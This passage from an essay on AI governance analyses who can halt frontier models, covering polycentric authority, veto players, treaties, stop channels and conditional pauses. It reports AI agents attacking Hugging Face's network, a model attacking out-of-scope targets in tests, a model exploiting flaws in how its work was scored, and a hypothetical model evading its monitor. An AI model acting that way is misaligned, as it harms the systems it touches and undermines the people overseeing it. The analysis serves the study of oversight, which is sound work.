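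Anthropic's management could order both halts without a vote by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also did not need an unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic had made one in its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, committing to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, five months before the halts. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

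The July halts are weak evidence that the old promise was unnecessary. Suspending some tests and training environments is a much smaller sacrifice than ceasing to develop more powerful models, which the promise covered. Anthropic also removed the promise without needing the consent of any regulator or customer. A commitment that its maker can withdraw offers little protection when keeping it would require a large sacrifice, which is when people most want one.

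### Why the companies paused

OpenAI's management could halt the work because it controlled the company's models and research systems and did not need the agreement of investors, Microsoft or a government. If those parties had also held vetoes, the ExploitGym runs might have continued for days after the company linked them to the attack.

But OpenAI had the same authority on 27 June, when staff left the run going, and on 7 July, when testing resumed, so authority doesn't explain why the company stopped when it did. Better information is a more convincing explanation, since OpenAI acted within about a day once an alert led its investigators to the wider problem. That concentrated authority also let it restart without an independent check.

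Outside pressure is harder to assess. OpenAI began to contain the agents on 20 July, before the public knew it was involved, so public anger cannot have caused those first steps. But OpenAI already knew that Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, so it had little reason to expect its role to stay secret. The August pause came after weeks of scrutiny, during which more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had called for an international ability to slow development. OpenAI's management had reason to take its employees' views seriously, because in 2023 they had shown that they could overturn a board decision.

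OpenAI had earlier suspended the long-running model, seemingly without much outside pressure. This suggests that a company will sometimes stop a misbehaving model on its own initiative, at least when only its own staff are using it.

The low cost of the pauses explains their scope better than their timing. Product work continued in August, and Altman assured customers that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

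OpenAI said the pauses had come at "great cost", without giving a total, and estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public example of a leading developer delaying a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, since it kept a planned product off the market. It is the best evidence against the view that companies stop only when stopping costs them little.

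None of these halts withdrew a model from customers because of misalignment. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though a research model did most of the damage, and the public version of GPT-5.6 stayed in service throughout. OpenAI had a reason to treat the two versions differently, since in its later tests the public product's safeguards and instructions reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI was selling the model, and it gathered this evidence after the attack without taking the model offline.

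## Independent centres of authority and the role of other governments

In July 2026 Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents from its network without asking OpenAI, a regulator or a court for permission. It needed nobody's consent to act on its own systems, but it had no power over agents running elsewhere. Political scientists call an arrangement polycentric when many such bodies govern separate domains and take account of one another.

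### Polycentric governance

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren developed the idea of polycentricity in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where many local governments supplied police, water and other services side by side. *Polycentrism* quotes a definition in which formally independent centres take account of one another when they compete, cooperate by contract, or turn to "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, add that each centre has limited powers and that all of them operate under a common set of rules. McGinnis stresses that nobody can presume order will follow, and that only evidence can show whether formally independent centres act independently in practice.

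Elinor Ostrom tested the theory on police forces. Her paper *Beyond Markets and States* (2010) describes how her team compared neighbourhoods served by small independent departments with similar ones served by a large city force, first in Indianapolis and then in Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere. The researchers found no case in which a large central department outperformed the small ones across their measures. A later study of 80 metropolitan areas found that departments rarely duplicated one another's services. Efficiency was higher where many forces patrolled the streets but only a few organisations ran shared services, such as radio communications and crime laboratories.

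A similar division might suit AI, with several bodies able to order a stop and one well-equipped laboratory testing models for all of them. But the laboratory's mistakes would mislead all the bodies at once. The police studies also measured routine services under a shared legal system, not emergencies that cross borders.

Ostrom's later research on fisheries, forests and irrigation identified conditions that help people manage a shared resource for a long time. The resource and its users have clear boundaries, monitors answer to the users, penalties start small, and disputes are easy to settle. Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. A model's weights can cross a border in minutes, and outside monitors depend on the developers for access.

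The case for independent centres also depends on how far a failure spreads. Suppose any fisheries agency has a one in ten chance of adopting a ruinous policy. If one agency decides for three fisheries, there is a 10 per cent chance that all three fail. If each fishery has its own agency and the agencies decide independently, the chance that all three fail falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 27.1 per cent. Fishing communities are better off with separate agencies, because the surviving fisheries can keep supplying fish and the others can copy their rules. For AI, separate authorities could be much worse than a single one if one escaped model can do harm everywhere.

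### Separate halts and joint halts

In the veto-player model, nothing changes until every player agrees, whereas in a polycentric system each centre can change what happens in its own domain. Suppose N4 runs on equal numbers of servers in three countries, and each government independently recognises a real danger with probability 0.8. If a halt requires all three to agree, every copy stops in 51.2 per cent of dangerous cases and none stops in the rest.

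If each government can halt the copies on its own territory, the chance that every copy stops is still 51.2 per cent. But on average 80 per cent of the copies stop, and at least some stop in 99.2 per cent of cases. A partial halt helps if the harm grows with the number of copies still running, as it would if N4 were sending bad orders to hospitals. It helps much less if one remaining copy could spread.

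Governments that watch one another can do better. Suppose that when one government halts N4, any government that at first saw no danger re-examines the evidence, and changes its mind in three-quarters of cases where the danger is real. Governments then stop every copy in 85.4 per cent of dangerous cases. If they all automatically followed the first to act, they would stop every copy in 99.2 per cent of dangerous cases, but at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent per government, they would also halt N4 worldwide in 27.1 per cent of safe cases. Polycentric governance therefore works best when a halt elsewhere leads officials to re-examine the evidence rather than follow automatically.

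### One international body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares a single global institution with several separate ones, using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

A central body can have more influence and prevent contradictory rules. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental agreements have no comparable central body. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons although they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Separate institutions also hold separate meetings, which poorer countries and campaign groups struggle to attend.

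The main arguments against centralisation are that it is slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. A later round of talks, which began in 1986 with 125 parties, took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38 per cent. The slower pace with more parties fits the veto-player model, but the later talks also covered more subjects, so the number of parties cannot explain the whole difference. A single institution may also be easier for lobbyists to capture than many, and if it fails, there may be nothing else in place to do its work.

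Cihon and colleagues also describe a choice between broad participation and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. Smaller agreements can be stricter, but the countries they leave out can turn to a more lenient forum. Forum shopping sometimes helps, however, as when campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines moved to a new forum and obtained a ban.

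Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body could be beneficial if well designed but might be worse than fragmentation if badly designed. They recommend monitoring whether existing institutions contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps. Their cases mostly concern writing rules over years, so they provide little evidence about halting N4 within hours. A global body could halt it that quickly only if its members had already given its officials the power to act without a new vote.

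### Three questions for every centre

Rosenbacke and colleagues also draw on polycentric theory, but they look for steps that nobody has to negotiate. They want every developer, investor, regulator and major user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
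- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a measurable number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has never tested its stop should say so. Each party can also apply pressure in its own way. Legislatures can attach the questions to defence budgets, pension funds can vote their shares, and hospitals can refuse to buy from a developer that does not answer.

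For the third question, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap would be a warning sign that unresolved findings were passing from one generation to the next, though it would not prove that a model was dangerous.

After publication, a contract would give outside supervisors the power to block certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside an isolated test environment. Developers would pay into a common fund so that none paid its own supervisor. Legislation would come last, and would be needed because a company can withdraw from a contract when obeying it becomes expensive.

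At Northmoor, answering the first question in advance would tell the engineer whom to call about the gap in the log, but it would not give anyone outside the company the power to halt N4. Even a supervisor with that power might not use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the kind of record-keeping they recommend.

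### Several places to interrupt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt a running agent, from the model to the electricity supply. He proposes that the law require whoever controls each place to maintain the ability to stop the agent there, and to use it when ordered. He calls this plural interruptibility.

Under his plan, an oversight agency could give emergency orders to cloud companies, model hosts and the services that carry AI agents' requests to their tools. In each order, the agency would state its reasons, limit disruption to other users and specify who could certify that the conditions for a restart had been met. The order would expire after a short period unless officials showed it was still necessary.

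Extra stopping points help if one fails, but an effective halt may need several to work together. Even a single agency would have to reach every firm, decide the order of the stops and confirm that each had worked. If different agencies supervised developers and cloud companies, they would also have to coordinate with each other. For N4, a mistake in the order could be serious. Cutting the power first, for example, might corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

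After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, security companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". Perez would therefore require every firm involved in a deployment to agree on an interruption plan beforehand.

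He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails. Some actions could have a delay before they become irreversible, and hospitals could be required to keep a minimum service going without AI. If suppliers received N4's orders only after an hour, Northmoor could cancel suspicious ones. A manual ordering system would also make a false stop less harmful, so officials would have less reason to hesitate.

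### When safeguards create new failures

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, has argued that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. The safeguards may interact in unexpected ways or fail from the same cause. People may neglect their duties because they assume somebody else is watching, and managers may take greater risks because they feel protected.

The builders of the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan added metal plates as a safety measure. In October 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

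Attackers could similarly exploit stopping points for AI. Suppose each independent stop channel fails 20 per cent of the time when N4 needs to stop, and has a 1 per cent chance of being hijacked each year.

| Stop channels | Chance that all fail when needed | Chance of at least one hijacking in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.9% |

Going from one channel to three makes a necessary halt far more reliable. Going from three to five adds little reliability but increases the risk of hijacking by almost two percentage points a year. If N4 seldom needs stopping, the two extra channels could do more harm than good. Perez recommends that systems verify the identity and authority of anyone ordering a stop, using a mechanism that the agent cannot disable.

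Neglect is harder to prevent with technology. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Passengers walked by for more than twenty minutes, but none of them pressed the stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Such cases are rare, and somebody intervenes in most public conflicts captured on video. But Northmoor could make a similar mistake by releasing N5 after weaker tests, assuming that one of several outside bodies would catch any problem.

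### Treaties and domestic veto players

One government's halt does not cover countries whose governments have not acted, so governments may want a treaty. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with one another and also with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose support they need at home. An agreement can take effect only if it succeeds at both levels.

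Suppose two countries negotiate a minimum restriction for models like N4, on the earlier scale from 0 (unrestricted) to 100 (shut down). Without a treaty, N4 stays at 10. The second country would accept any minimum of 45 or higher, but refuses to admit foreign inspectors for a lower one.

| Who must consent in the first country | Strictest limit it can ratify | Limits both countries accept |
|---|---|---|
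| President (ideal 60) | 100 | 45 to 100 |
| President and Senate (pivotal senator's ideal 34) | 58 | 45 to 58 |
| President, Senate and trade committee (ideal 25) | 40 | None |

Each additional domestic veto player can narrow the range of possible treaties but never widen it. The voting rule also matters. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. Suppose 100 senators have ideal limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, the current limit is 10, and each senator would accept any limit at least as close to their ideal as the current one. The strictest limit that 51 senators would accept is then 90, but the strictest that 67 would accept is 58.

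A moderate domestic constraint can help a negotiator by making it credible that she cannot concede more. But if both sides' constraints are too tight, no treaty is possible. Uncertainty about ratification also weakens promises, because a president may be unable to deliver what she sincerely promised.

Domestic division can make an international agreement easier to reach. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Groups within each government already favoured the policy that other countries were requesting, and international pressure strengthened them. A foreign demand for an AI pause might similarly help officials who wanted a pause but had lost the argument at home.

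Avoiding ratification reduces the number of veto players, but it also makes an agreement easier to leave. The United States joined the Paris Agreement by presidential decision, and a later president withdrew the same way. An AI pause agreed by two leaders alone could start quickly, but either leader or a successor could end it just as quickly.

### What other governments can do

Without a treaty, foreign governments have different kinds of influence, and few of them can stop a running model outside their territory.

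The Netherlands and Japan can withhold equipment needed to make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies make other essential tools. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Chinese firms could still buy equipment from US allies. After months of negotiation, Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and Dutch licensing rules followed in September, almost eleven months after the American ones. The Dutch government extended its controls in 2024 and 2025.

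Both governments were therefore close to being veto players over an effective policy, although Washington could pressure them by restricting equipment that used American technology. Their controls may slow the production of chips for future models, but they do not halt a model whose developer already has the necessary chips.

European organisations that wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos were in a weaker position because they could ask for it but not compel it. Anthropic chose the model's users, the White House had opposed adding more, and the later Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The European Commission can restrict general-purpose models on the EU market and, according to Perez, can request access to evaluate them, but neither power clearly entitles Europeans to use a model that its developer has kept off their market.

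The United Kingdom mainly advises. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' agreement, but it cannot legally block a release, and developers are free to disagree with its findings. On 28 September 2026, The Next Web reported the institute's finding that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. OpenAI had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the test, so the figure does not describe the public version. The company had begun releasing Astra more than three weeks before the report. A British parliamentary committee called in September for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

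The United States and China can each restrict companies on their own territory, but their new dialogue gives neither authority over the other's models. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. A warning sent through the channel could prompt the other government to order a halt at home. It could also help officials distinguish a rogue agent from a deliberate attack, which participants in RAND's exercise struggled to do. But the government receiving the warning would still have to decide whether to believe it.

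### If others continue

The most common objection to a local pause is that rivals will carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company that stops alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026.

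Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coordinated response in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Evaluators would work inside the leading companies, which would agree not to pass certain capability levels before meeting stated conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting evaluators. But according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei thought that the need democracies felt to stay ahead of China limited how much they could slow down, and that the more ambitious forms of global agreement were unlikely.

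His objection applies much more to a pause in development than to an emergency halt. If N4 is evading its monitor, switching it off removes that danger even if every competitor continues. But pausing N5 to give society more time may gain little, because a rival may soon release something similar.

If only the leading company pauses, it delays a dangerous capability by the length of the pause or by its lead over the next company, whichever is shorter. Suppose three companies would reach the capability after 12, 14 and 17 months. If the first pauses for six months, the capability arrives after 14 months instead of 12. If the first two pause for six months, it arrives after 17, and if all three do, after 18. Two months could be enough to repair a security flaw but would probably not be enough to solve alignment. A pause could also leave a less careful company in the lead.

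A conditional agreement reduces a company's risk of pausing alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that limits on training should take effect only after a set number of companies have signed. If each of five companies would sign with an independent probability of 0.7, the chance that all five sign is about 17 per cent, but the chance that at least three do is about 84 per cent. A threshold of three therefore makes an agreement more likely than requiring all five, which would make each company a veto player over the pause, but it leaves up to two companies free to continue.

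The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a more ambitious proposal in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor runs above 10^22. Governments would track AI chips and inspect any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The institute acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. Both countries would also have to overcome the domestic obstacles that the two-level game describes.

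Decentralised training makes enforcement harder. Developers normally train a large model on processors that sit close together because the processors exchange data constantly. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of processors run independently for long periods before sharing results. With eight groups, it performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

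The company Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100 processors across three continents. Each site could have as few as eight processors, half the proposed limit, so inspectors would have to discover that the sites were working together. The run needed roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, an amount that the proposed agreement would have monitored but not banned.

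Evasion on that scale would be slow. Running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 112 H100s would need more than eight months to reach 10^24 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times as many to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and later frontier models have used far more. A secret network could grow, and better methods could produce more capable models from the same computing power, so a halt of this kind would become less secure over time. It would still delay the largest projects, which need data centres that are hard to hide.

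A local stop can also lead to others. One regulator's grounding of the 737 MAX preceded many more, and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records and halt some work. Neither case proves the first stop caused the later ones, because everyone was responding to much of the same evidence. But a stop can have this effect only if others know about it. Perez notes that Anthropic had undone part of a model's training in February 2026 after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and had frozen some training environments in April. The company disclosed neither decision until August, so for months its competitors could not use them as a reason to check their own models.
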